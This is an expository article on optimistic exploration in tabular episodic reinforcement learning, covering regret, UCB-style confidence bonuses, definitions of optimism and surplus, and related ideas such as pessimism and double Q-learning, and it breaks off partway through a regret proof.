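# Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty in Finite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning

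## Episodic decision problems, regret, and the idea of optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for learning by trial and error. When an agent has little data about an action, it assumes the best outcome the data allow, then takes the action that looks best under that assumption. Statisticians developed the rule in the 1980s for repeated choices among a few gambles with unknown odds. It has since become the main tool for proving that a reinforcement-learning algorithm (a program that improves its behaviour from the rewards it collects) wastes little of its experience. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* as exploration added deliberately to gather information that improves later performance.

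The rule is easiest to study in problems small enough that everything the agent has to learn fits in a table.

### The decision problem

A finite-horizon Markov decision process, or episodic MDP, is a decision problem that an agent faces repeatedly in episodes of H steps. At step h the agent observes its current state s, picks an action a, collects a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. After step H the episode ends and a new one begins.

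The problem is tabular when it has finitely many states (S) and actions (A). The agent can then keep a separate entry for each state and action at each of the H steps, or SAH entries in all. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that makes 1,000 entries.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities P, and the difficulty lies in learning them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows the rewards, as does most of the literature, because unknown rewards add only minor technical complications.

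A policy π specifies an action for every state at every step. It depends on the step because the best action in the same state can change during an episode. Early on, it may be better to move toward states where larger rewards are available later, while at the last step only the immediate reward counts.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. Its value function V^πₕ(s) is the expected reward still to come from state s at step h. Its Q-function Q^πₕ(s, a) is the expected reward still to come when the agent first takes action a there and follows π afterwards. A star marks the values of the best policy, and those satisfy the Bellman equation:

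The optimal value functions satisfy Q★ₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V★ₕ₊₁(s′), where the sum is over next states s′ and V★ₕ(s) is the largest Q★ₕ(s, a) over all actions a.

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. There is no reward after step H, so the value there is zero, and an agent that knew P could compute Q★ by working backwards from there to step 1. The best policy is the greedy policy for Q★, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

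A two-step example with two states, "low" and "high", shows the calculation. Every episode starts in low. There, the action "stay" gives a reward of 0.3 and keeps the agent in low. The action "climb" gives no reward and moves the agent to high with probability 0.5; otherwise the agent remains in low. In high, both actions give a reward of 1.

| Step and state | Q★ of "stay" | Q★ of "climb" | V★ |
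|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2, low | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Step 1, low | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.65 |

The best policy climbs at step 1 and, if the climb fails, stays at step 2. The gap of an action is the expected reward an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Staying at step 1 has a gap of 0.05.

Now suppose the agent has to estimate the 0.5 from its own attempts. It climbs in five episodes and reaches high twice, so its estimate is 0.4. With 0.4 in place of 0.5, the Bellman equation gives climbing a value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. That is less than 0.6, so the agent stays from then on. Staying produces no data about climbing, so the estimate never changes. With a true probability of 0.5, five climbs succeed at most twice exactly half the time, so at least half of all agents that climb five times and then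 trust their estimates end up with the wrong policy.

### Regret

Regret puts a number on such mistakes. If πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k and sₖ the state in which that episode starts, then the regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ [V★₁(sₖ) − V^πₖ₁(sₖ)], summing over k = 1, …, K.

Each term is the best policy's expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy, so it is never negative and does not depend on luck in that episode. In the example above, an agent that always stays has a regret of 0.05 per episode, or 50 after 1,000 episodes, and the total keeps growing at that rate. Since the total reward in an episode is between 0 and H, regret after K episodes cannot exceed HK. Here, an agent counts as learning when its regret grows more slowly than K, because its average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues point out that regret includes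 both the reward lost directly through exploratory actions and the reward lost when too little exploration leaves the agent with a poor policy.

The natural benchmark is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over problems of a given size. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives it as on the order of √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 63,000 after 10,000 episodes. The average loss is then 6.3 per episode, almost a third of the maximum return of 20. After a million episodes, it falls to 0.63.

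A low regret also yields a single good policy, which is often what people want. Chen and colleagues show this by randomly picking one of the K policies the agent has played. Its expected shortfall is the regret divided by K, so a regret of √(SAH³K) becomes a shortfall of √(SAH³/K). A shortfall of ε therefore requires on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. In the problem with 1,000 table entries, a shortfall of 1 takes around 400,000 episodes.

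### Two conventions that change the formulas

Papers on this subject use different conventions, which can make equal results look unequal. Some count time in episodes, K, and others in steps, T = KH. Some allow the transition probabilities to vary over the H steps of an episode (stage-dependent transitions), while others require them to be the same at every step (time-homogeneous transitions).

The stage-dependent problem is harder than the time-homogeneous one because what the agent learns about an action at step 3 does not help at step 7, so its experience is spread over H times as many entries. Belomestny and colleagues make this precise by rewriting a stage-dependent problem as a time-homogeneous one with HS states, one copy of each state for each step. Regret grows with the square root of the number of states, so it is larger by a factor of √H in the stage-dependent problem.

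| Transitions | Optimal rate in episodes K | The same rate in steps T = KH |
|---|---|---|
| Time-homogeneous | √(H²SAK) | √(HSAT) |
| Stage-dependent | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAT) |

Papers on episodic reinforcement learning use T for different quantities, so different regret bounds can look identical. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives √(H²SAT) as the best possible rate for stage-dependent transitions, where T counts steps. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression for time-homogeneous transitions, where T counts episodes. The two rates differ by a factor of √H, which is about 4.5 when an episode has 20 steps. To make bounds comparable, Jin and colleagues multiply an earlier bound by Azar, Osband and Munos by √H, because its proof assumed the same transitions at every step.

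Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step's reward is at most 1, the total reward in an episode can reach H. Some papers cap the total at 1 instead, which divides every regret by H. The bounds below are stated in terms of the number of episodes K, allow transitions to depend on the stage, and assume rewards of up to 1 per step, so the benchmark rate is √(H³SAK).

### Why random exploration fails

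The agent gave up climbing after five attempts, and the simplest way to make it try again is to add noise to its choices. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually follows its estimates but takes a uniformly random action with some small probability ε. Under Boltzmann exploration, it always chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls such methods "dithering" and describes them as the most widely used kind of exploration in reinforcement learning at the time. Dithering would work in the two-step example, because occasional random climbs would keep correcting the estimate until the agent had it right. However, the paper objects that dithering never rules out bad actions, so the agent keeps losing reward on them after it has learned that they are bad.

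Dithering breaks down when a reward requires a long run of correct choices. In a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each, suppose one action moves the agent along the chain and the other drops it into a dead end where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1, received after the twentieth correct choice. Until the agent first collects it, all its estimates are zero, so the greedy rule cannot distinguish between the actions and the agent plays at random. The chance of making 20 correct choices in a row is 1 in 2^20. The agent needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to see the reward, and after a million episodes there is still a 39% chance that it has not seen it.

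*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyzes the same kind of chain for any length and finds that the number of episodes doubles with each extra link. The paper also finds that, early in training, the distribution of returns on the chain is much like that of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious for hard exploration.

A million is a poor figure because the problem is tiny. The chain has 20 positions with two actions each, so its table has only 40 entries. An agent that kept track of which actions it had already tried, as an optimistic agent does, could fill in the table with about 20 failures. Random play instead searches over whole sequences of actions, of which there are 1,048,576.

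Jin and colleagues describe a version with larger losses, the "combination lock", which they trace back to Koenig and Simmons in 1993. For the first half of the episode, one special action keeps the agent in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. In the second half, the special state gives a reward of 1 per step, so the best policy earns H/2. In Jin and colleagues' example, Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its Q-values directly from experience, starts with all Q-values at zero and explores by ε-greedy. No Q-value changes until the agent plays the entire combination, which has a probability of at most A^(−H/2) in each episode. Until then, the agent loses H/2 in every episode. With H = 40 and two actions, the expected loss before the first success is about 21 million. With four actions, the expected wait is more than a trillion episodes.

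### Optimism with a single state

The cure is easiest to see when there is no planning. As Belomestny and colleagues note, an MDP with S = 1 and H = 1 is a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("arms") and pulls one per round. There are no transitions to learn, but the rewards are now random, with means the gambler does not know. Regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times the number of times the gambler pulls it.

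A learner chooses between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner knows this. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, but the learner does not know this probability. The learner pulls B four times and gets a reward of 1 once.

A greedy learner now estimates B at 0.25, which is below 0.5, so it plays A. Pulling A gives it no information about B, so the estimate never changes and the learner never returns to B. It loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. An arm with a success rate of 0.6 gives at most one success in four pulls about 18% of the time, so this bad start is not unusual.

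An optimistic learner asks how good B could still be. The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If n independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Set this probability equal to a small number δ, the confidence parameter, and solve for x:

x = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This x is the bonus. The learner adds it to the average, and for any given n the sum is at least the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01 and n = 4, the bonus is √(4.605/8) = 0.76, so B scores 0.25 + 0.76 = 1.01 against 0.5 for A. No arm here can have a mean above 1, so a score of 1.01 means that four pulls have not ruled out any value at the upper end. The learner pulls B again. As it keeps pulling, the average drifts towards 0.6 and the bonus shrinks. After 100 pulls the bonus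 is 0.15 and the score is typically near 0.75, so the learner correctly stays with B.

Suppose instead that B is the worse arm, with a true mean of 0.4. The optimistic learner would still go back to it, and its average would settle near 0.4. B's score stays above 0.5 as long as the bonus exceeds 0.1, and the bonus reaches 0.1 when n = 4.605/(2 × 0.01), or about 230 pulls. Each of these pulls earns 0.1 less on average than a pull of arm A, so the learner typically loses about 23 in total reward before it rules B out. If B has a run of low rewards, the learner drops it sooner and loses less. After that it plays A and loses nothing more.

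The optimist's mistake adds about 23 to its regret in total, while the greedy learner's mistake adds 0.1 every round indefinitely. An overestimate leads the learner to pull the arm and collect data that correct the estimate, whereas an underestimate leads it to avoid the arm, so it gets no new data to correct the error.

### Good or informative

In their lecture slides *Exploration in Tabular MDPs*, Sham Kakade and Kianté Brantley give two reasons why an arm can have the highest score. Either the learner has pulled it so rarely that its bonus is large, in which case another pull is informative, or its bonus is small, in which case the score is close to the arm's true value and the arm is good.

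The argument behind it takes three lines. Suppose that every bonus does cover its estimation error, in both directions. Then:

- the best arm's score is at least the best arm's true mean;
- the chosen arm's score is at least the best arm's score, because the learner chose the highest;
- the chosen arm's score is at most its own true mean plus twice its bonus.

Together, these bound the loss in any round by twice the bonus of the chosen arm. The loss can therefore be large only while that bonus is large, and the bonus shrinks each time the arm is pulled.

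In the two-arm example, ruling out an arm with gap Δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) pulls and adds about ln(1/δ)/(2Δ) to the regret. A smaller gap adds more regret in total, even though each pull loses less, because it is harder to detect. With a gap of 0.01, the learner needs about 23,000 pulls and incurs a regret of 230. But over K rounds the arm can add at most ΔK, so very small gaps are harmless as well. Regret is largest when these two amounts are equal. For 10,000 rounds, this happens at a gap of about 0.015, where the regret is about 152, or √(K ln(1/δ)/2). This trade-off is why regret typically grows as the square root of K.

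Chen and colleagues carry out the calculation for A arms with noisier rewards, normally distributed around their means with variance 1. They show that the expected regret is at most 8√(AK ln(K²/δ)), whatever the gaps Δ are. They also give a second bound, 10 ln(K²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, which is often much tighter when the gaps are large.

The K² inside these logarithms is there because the learner checks its scores after every round. The 1% in the example holds for one particular number of pulls, but over thousands of rounds the learner has thousands of chances to meet a misleading score. Chen and colleagues therefore allow each check to fail with probability only δ/K². In the two-arm example with 10,000 rounds, this replaces ln(100) = 4.6 with ln(10^10) = 23. The learner then needs about 1,150 pulls to drop an arm with mean 0.4, and the resulting regret rises from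 23 to 115. This stricter requirement adds a logarithmic factor to the bounds. Chen and colleagues credit Audibert and Bubeck with removing the factor for bandits in 2009, using a more refined method.

### Where the idea came from

Chen and colleagues attribute the principle to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, and the method of scoring arms by upper confidence bounds to that paper and a 1987 paper by Lai. Lai and Robbins also proved that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit problem must have regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, with a constant that depends on how hard it is to tell the arms apart. Their scores came close to this minimum in the long run but were awkward to compute, since they could depend on an arm's whole sequence of past rewards. In 1995 Rajeev Agrawal introduced simpler scores that need only the average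 reward of each arm and the number of pulls.

The version that most people now learn is UCB1, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002. It pulls each arm once. After that, in round t, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. This is the Hoeffding bonus from the two-arm example with δ = 1/t⁴, so the learner demands more certainty the longer it plays. The growing ln t has a useful side effect. While the learner ignores an arm, that arm's bonus creeps upwards, and sooner or later the arm gets another pull. An arm that fell out of favour through bad luck always has a way back, which a fixed δ does not provide. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that the regret of UCB1 is logarithmic after any finite number of rounds, where the earlier results held only in the limit, and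 they needed no assumption about the rewards except that they lie in a known range.

Auer also helped extend the principle to problems with many states, in the 2010 algorithm UCRL2. This was a substantial step because a slot machine gives its reward immediately, while much of what an action earns in an MDP may come many steps later, from states the agent has hardly visited. A bonus at the end of an episode helps only if it also raises the estimates at the start, where the agent decides which way to go. The Bellman equation carries the bonus back to those earlier estimates.

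## What makes an algorithm optimistic

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, define exactly how high an agent's estimates must be for it to count as optimistic. Their definition covers algorithms with and without a learned model. They wrote that all recent low-regret algorithms for finite-horizon MDPs at the time were optimistic.

### The definition

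In every episode, an optimistic algorithm computes a table of estimates Q̄, the optimistic Q-function, and plays a policy such that:

- Q̄(s, a) = 0 at step H + 1, after the episode has ended;
- Q̄ₕ(s, a) ≥ Q★ₕ(s, a) for every state s, action a and step h;
- in every state and at every step, the policy takes an action with the highest Q̄-value.

V̄ₕ(s) stands for that highest value.

The backward calculation starts from the zero. The inequality applies to the whole table, including actions that are plainly bad and states the agent has never seen. The agent acts greedily with respect to Q̄ and adds no random actions, so all its exploration comes from the overestimates.

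In the two-step example, the agent that climbed five times and reached "high" twice was not optimistic, because it estimated the value of climbing at 0.58 and the true value is 0.65. A bonus of 0.35 would raise its estimate to 0.93, above the true value. Its estimate for staying, 0.6, needs no bonus because it equals Q★ exactly, since the agent knows the rewards and staying involves no chance.

No bonus computed from data can guarantee the inequality with certainty, because the data can be unrepresentative by chance. For example, five climbs in a row all fail with probability 1/32, even though climbing is the better action. Simchowitz and Jamieson therefore call an algorithm optimistic if it meets the definition with probability at least 1 − δ.

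That probability covers the entire run. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, state the guarantee for all states, actions, steps and episodes simultaneously. This requires a larger logarithm in the agent's bonus, as it does for the bandit learner that checks its scores after every round. With 1,000 table entries, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the logarithm in their bonus is 21.4, compared with 4.6 for a single check, so the bonus is a little over twice as large.

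If an inequality fails in some run, the proof does not bound that run's regret, which could be as large as HK. Simchowitz and Jamieson set δ = 1/(HK) so that such runs add at most 1 to the expected regret. The agent cannot check whether its estimates are optimistic, because that would require knowing Q★.

### Surplus and strong optimism

The inequality compares Q̄ with Q★, which nobody can observe during learning. A second comparison is more useful in proofs. It sets Q̄ at one step against Q̄ at the next:

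Eₕ(s, a) = Q̄ₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) − Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V̄ₕ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′.

Simchowitz and Jamieson call E the surplus, and Foster and Rakhlin call it the Bellman residual. It is the estimate minus the value calculated from the true rewards, the true transition probabilities and the agent's own estimates for the next step.

The agent with the bonus of 0.35 estimates the value of climbing at 0.93. The true average of V̄ at the next step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the reward for climbing is 0, so the surplus is 0.93 − 0.65 = 0.28. This is less than the bonus because the unlucky data lowered the estimate by 0.07. In general, when an algorithm learns a model, the surplus is the bonus plus the error in the estimated average.

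Definition 3.1 in the paper has a sign error. It prints the bracket as r − p·V̄ instead of r + p·V̄. The correct sign appears in the paper's own notation table and proofs, in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021), and in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025). When Q̄ is Q★, the surplus should be zero everywhere by the Bellman equation, but the misprinted formula gives twice the expected value of the next state.

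An algorithm is strongly optimistic if no surplus is negative. This implies optimism, and the proof works backwards through the episode:

1. After the last step, V̄ and V★ are both zero.
2. Suppose V̄ is at least V★ in every state at step h + 1. Since the surplus at step h is not negative, Q̄ₕ(s, a) is at least rₕ(s, a) plus the true average of V̄ₕ₊₁.
3. That is at least rₕ(s, a) plus the true average of V★ₕ₊₁, which is Q★ₕ(s, a).
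4. Taking the highest value over actions on both sides gives V̄ₕ ≥ V★ₕ, and the argument moves back one step.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent in the two-step example sets every estimate at step 2 to 1, the largest possible value, and both estimates at step 1 to 0.7. Every entry is at least Q★, so the agent is optimistic. But the surplus of climbing is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, because the estimate at step 1 is lower than the estimates at step 2.

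Strong optimism is useful in contextual bandits, where actions do not affect the next state. The average next value is then the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when the agent compares them. If the agent picks an inferior action, that action's reward plus surplus must be at least the best action's reward plus surplus. Under strong optimism the best action's surplus is not negative, so the inferior action's surplus must be at least as large as its gap. Without strong optimism, Simchowitz and Jamieson's regret bound for this setting depends more heavily on H. Their algorithm StrongEuler adds an extra bonus to guarantee strong optimism, but they note that their main results do not need it.

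The surplus is harder to work with in Q-learning. A Q-learning agent doesn't estimate transition probabilities and updates from the one next state it has just seen. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) finds that the surplus in one episode therefore depends closely on the value estimates of earlier episodes.

### Estimates that test the definition

An algorithm could set every estimate at step h to H − h + 1, the largest reward that could still come. No true value can exceed this, so the inequality holds with certainty and no δ is needed. But all actions are then tied, so every policy is greedy. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the first action on its list will play the same policy forever. In the 20-step chain described earlier, one wrong action at any link forfeits the only reward. If the first action on the list is wrong at any link, the agent misses the reward of 1 in every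 episode, and its regret over K episodes is K.

Every policy is greedy for the constant estimate, so the definition alone allows any sequence of policies, including one that plays the worst policy in every episode. Requiring strong optimism does not exclude any of them, because the surplus of the constant estimate is 1 − rₕ(s, a), which is never negative.

The problem is that the surplus never shrinks. In the two-step example, an agent that always stays has a surplus of 0.7 at each step, however many episodes it plays. Foster and Rakhlin therefore want an optimistic algorithm to have estimates that are optimistic with high probability and Bellman residuals that are small. A useful bonus helps with both because it is large enough to cover the error and shrinks as data accumulate.

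Q★ also meets the definition, with equality everywhere. Its surpluses are all zero and its greedy policy is optimal, so the regret is zero. An optimistic estimate can therefore be exact. The agent overestimates because it does not know Q★, and a smaller overestimate is better as long as the inequality holds.

If we subtract 0.01 from every entry of Q★, the estimates are too low everywhere and so not optimistic, but the order of the actions is unchanged and the regret is still zero. Optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for low regret. It is useful because an algorithm can achieve it without knowing Q★, and to bound the regret it is then enough to prove that the surpluses are small.

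### How much of the definition the regret proof uses

The next section gives the full proof, which uses an identity that Foster and Rakhlin state for any estimates, optimistic or not. If Q̄ is zero after the last step and the agent acts greedily, then V̄ in the starting state minus the true value of the agent's policy there equals the expected sum of the surpluses along the agent's path.

The zero end value matters because the surpluses would not include an error in it. Adding 5 to every entry of Q★, including those after the last step, leaves all surpluses at zero but makes V̄ 5 too high. Greedy play matters because V̄ must be the estimate for the action the agent takes. An agent that sometimes acts at random loses reward that the surpluses do not include.

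The proof uses the inequality with Q★ only once, to replace the unknown V★ in the starting state with the larger V̄. The regret of the episode is then at most the expected sum of surpluses. Foster and Rakhlin remark that the proof needs only the initial value to be optimistic. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* uses the same condition to analyse an algorithm that randomises its estimates.

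This leaves four versions of the requirement, each of which implies the ones below it:

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong optimism | Every surplus is at least 0 |
| Optimism | Q̄ₕ(s, a) ≥ Q★ₕ(s, a) for every state, action and step |
| Optimistic values | V̄ₕ(s) ≥ V★ₕ(s) for every state and step |
| Start-state optimism | V̄₁(s₁) ≥ V★₁(s₁) for the state s₁ in which the episode starts |

The weakest version allows estimates that look quite wrong. Suppose the agent in the two-step example has these values:

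| Step, state and action | Q̄ | Q★ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, low, stay | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Step 1, low, climb | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Step 2, low, stay | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Step 2, low, climb | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, high, both actions | 1 | 1 |

The agent underestimates the value of the best action at step 1 and of the state "low" at step 2. Start-state optimism still holds because V̄ at the start is 0.7, which exceeds the optimal value of 0.65. The agent stays twice and earns 0.6, so its regret is 0.05. Its surpluses are 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2 at step 1 and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 at step 2, and their sum, 0.1, bounds the regret.

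Most algorithms still ensure that the inequality holds for the whole table, because they compute the estimates backwards from the last step, and the easiest way to make the first step's estimates high enough is to make every later step's estimates high enough too. The slack in the weaker version matters for the algorithms of 2026, which let estimates fall below the true value by a controlled amount.

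### Optimistic starting values

Several ideas in reinforcement learning resemble optimism, and some share its name. The closest is to start all value estimates high and then learn as usual. *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* (Neustroev and de Weerdt, 2020) distinguishes this from adding confidence bonuses. A high starting value makes untried actions look good, while a bonus raises the estimate for an action already tried to the highest value that is still statistically plausible.

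The difference is how long the estimate stays at or above Q★. Many provably efficient versions of Q-learning replace the starting value at the first visit, so from then on only the bonus keeps the estimate high. For example, the slot machine from the previous section pays 1 with probability 0.6, and suppose the arm next to it always pays 0.5. A learner without bonuses starts its estimate for the slot machine at 1 and pulls it. With probability 0.4 it gets nothing, its estimate drops to 0, and it never pulls that machine again.

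A slower learning rate postpones the problem. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new observation, the starting value still has a weight of 12% after 20 visits, whether or not 20 visits were enough. One older variant in Neustroev and de Weerdt's comparison starts its estimates at the largest possible value divided by the weight that the starting value will have after the last update. For 100 updates at this learning rate, that is about 38,000 times the largest possible value. The estimates then satisfy the inequality throughout, much as the constant estimate does. The comparison lists this variant's regret as a question mark. A later section covers further problems with starting values in neural networks.

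### Optimism over a set of models

Optimism over models fits the definition exactly. The agent keeps the set of transition models that its data have not ruled out, and plays the policy with the highest value in the most favourable of them. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these model-optimistic algorithms, such as UCRL2, from value-optimistic ones, which add bonuses to the values. They prove that if the true transition model is in the set, the values computed by a model-optimistic algorithm are at least V★ in every state and at every step.

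They also prove, for a broad class of confidence sets, that every model-optimistic algorithm is equivalent to a value-optimistic one with suitable bonuses. In the two-step example, for instance, suppose every success probability up to 0.9 is still plausible after the five climbs. The most favourable model gives climbing a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, while the estimated probability of 0.4 gives 0.58. The difference, 0.35, is the bonus from the start of this section.

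Such algorithms are also strongly optimistic whenever the set contains the true probabilities. The average of V̄ under the most favourable probabilities in the set is then at least as high as under the true ones, so no surplus is negative.

### Overestimation by accident

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate, which is easy to mistake for optimism. An update moves the estimate of an action towards its reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates there contain errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example in which all actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The highest of two estimates is then too high by 1/3 on average, and the highest of ten by 9/11.

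*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines overestimation relative to the true value of the policy that is greedy in the current estimates, rather than V★, and that policy may be a poor one. Suppose an agent in the two-step example estimates the value of staying at 0.62 and climbing at 0.58. It stays and earns 0.6, so it overestimates its own policy. But its highest estimate is below V★ = 0.65, so it is not optimistic even at the start, and it will not try climbing again.

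An exploration bonus goes to states and actions whose value is uncertain, but Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that accidental overestimates appear only after an update. They describe these as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". Such overestimates don't necessarily lead the agent towards anything it should learn more about. In two Atari games where they were extreme, the scores of DQN, a Q-learning program that uses a neural network, dropped when the overestimation began.

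Using one set of estimates to choose the best next action and another to supply its value reduces overestimation. Nagarajan and colleagues train two such sets, and their agents overestimate less than those using an earlier partial remedy and outperform them on 47 of 57 Atari games. The agents explore by ε-greedy, so their exploration did not come from the overestimates that this method removes.

### Novelty and curiosity rewards

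Other agents explore because they receive extra reward for reaching rarely seen states or for outcomes they failed to predict. A reward that shrinks with the visit count can have the same form as an optimistic bonus. However, the resulting value estimates may not be at least Q★, because the designer usually picks the size of the reward by trial and error instead of deriving it from the statistical error.

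A novelty reward can be too small to make a learner optimistic. Suppose a slot machine with a true mean of 0.6 pays 1 on only one of its first four pulls, so its average is 0.25. An optimistic learner must add at least 0.35 to that average. A novelty reward of 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of pulls adds only 0.05. The total of 0.30 is below the other arm's 0.5, so the learner switches away from the better arm, as a greedy learner would.

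Rewarding an agent for surprise can also make it explore too much. A coin flip is as unpredictable after a million flips as after one, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep earning that reward by flipping the coin. An optimistic agent's bonus depends on how well it knows the coin's average payoff, so the bonus is close to zero after a million flips.

### Pessimism

Pessimism, which is used in offline learning, reverses the inequality. Chen and colleagues describe offline learning as a setting in which the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment. The agent still acts greedily and its estimates are still zero after the last step, but it subtracts the bonus so that, with high probability, its estimates are not too high.

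An offline learner subtracts the bonus because it will get no new data to correct an overestimate. Suppose the dataset contains one pull of an unfamiliar arm, which gave a reward of 1, and the alternative is an arm that always gives 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the bonus for a single pull is 1.52. An online learner can safely add it, but an offline learner has to commit to one arm. If it adds the bonus and the unfamiliar arm's true mean is 0.1, it loses an average of 0.4 per round. Subtracting the bonus gives the unfamiliar arm an estimate of −0.52, so the learner chooses the arm that gives 0.5.

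With enough data, a pessimistic algorithm chooses the uncertain arm. If the dataset held 1,000 pulls with an average of 0.6, the bonus would be 0.05, and the lower estimate of 0.55 would exceed 0.5.

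## Why overestimating values keeps regret low

An optimistic agent that acts on a wrong estimate collects the data that correct it. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, one try corrects the estimate completely, and the proof that regret stays low is a few lines long.

### When one try is enough

Suppose an agent knows that its environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always earns the same reward and leads to the same next state. It does not know these rewards and next states in advance, but trying an action once in a state reveals both. The agent estimates values backwards from the last step, using the observed reward and next state for each state-action pair it has tried and assuming the largest total reward still possible for each pair it has not. These estimates are never below the true optimal values, and the agent acts greedily on them.

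Two things can happen in an episode:

- The agent visits only pairs it has tried before. Its estimate for the starting state was then a sum of rewards it already knew, so it collects exactly that amount. The estimate was also at least V★, so the episode was optimal.
- The agent tries at least one new pair. There are only SA pairs, so this happens in at most SA episodes.

At most SA episodes are therefore suboptimal, however long the agent plays. Each adds at most H to the regret, so the regret never exceeds SAH. If the result of an action may differ from step to step, the agent has to try each pair at each step, and the limit on suboptimal episodes rises from SA to SAH.

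The 20-step chain described earlier has 21 states (20 positions and a dead end) with two actions in each, which makes 42 state-action pairs. An optimistic agent can therefore miss the reward of 1 in at most 42 episodes. Random play takes about a million episodes on average to find it.

The true number of failures is lower than 42. Suppose the agent values every untried pair at 1, the maximum total reward in an episode, and breaks every tie in the least helpful way. It fails twice while learning that neither action leads out of the dead end, then once at each of the positions 2 to 20, and earns the reward in the 22nd episode. It fails only 21 times because almost every failed episode tries two new pairs.

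The agent in this example needs no bonus because a single observation is exact, which leaves no error for a bonus to cover. For the slot machine in the previous section, high starting values were not enough because one unlucky pull erased them.

The argument extends beyond tables. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, Wen and Van Roy (2013) study an agent that starts with a set of candidate Q-functions and rules some out through experience. In each state it takes the action with the highest value that any remaining candidate allows. If the true Q★ is among the candidates, the number of episodes in which the agent acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension, a measure of how complex the set of candidates is. For a table, the eluder dimension equals the number of entries. Wen and Van Roy also warn that, unlike a table, an agent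 that generalises from one state to others can wrongly push an optimistic estimate below the true value, and may then stop exploring there.

### The argument with random transitions

When transitions are random, trying an action once reveals one possible next state but not its probability. The agent never finishes learning about a state-action pair, but its estimation error shrinks as visits accumulate. The proof therefore adds up these errors instead of counting newly visited pairs.

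The agent considered here learns a model. It estimates the probability of each next state as the share of its n visits that led there. It then works backwards from the last step and sets each Q̄ to the reward, plus the estimated average of V̄ at the next step, plus a bonus, and it never lets an estimate exceed H. The next section shows how the bonus guarantees optimism. Given that, the proof has four premises:

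1. The optimistic value of the starting state is at least V★, so the regret of an episode is at most the optimistic value minus the value that the agent's policy achieves.
2. That difference equals the expected sum of the surpluses along the path the agent plays.
3. The surplus of an entry with n visits is at most of order H/√n.
4. The sum of 1/√n over all visits in K episodes is at most 2√(SAH · KH).

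Multiplying H by 2√(SAH · KH) gives 2√(H⁴SAK), so regret grows at most like √(H⁴SAK), up to constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, √(H⁴SAK) is about 632,000. That is an average loss of about 0.63 per episode, where the largest possible reward is 10.

### Regret is at most the overestimate

The regret of an episode is V★₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁), where π is the agent's policy. The agent cannot compute V★, but if its estimates are optimistic, then

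V★₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁) ≤ V̄₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁).

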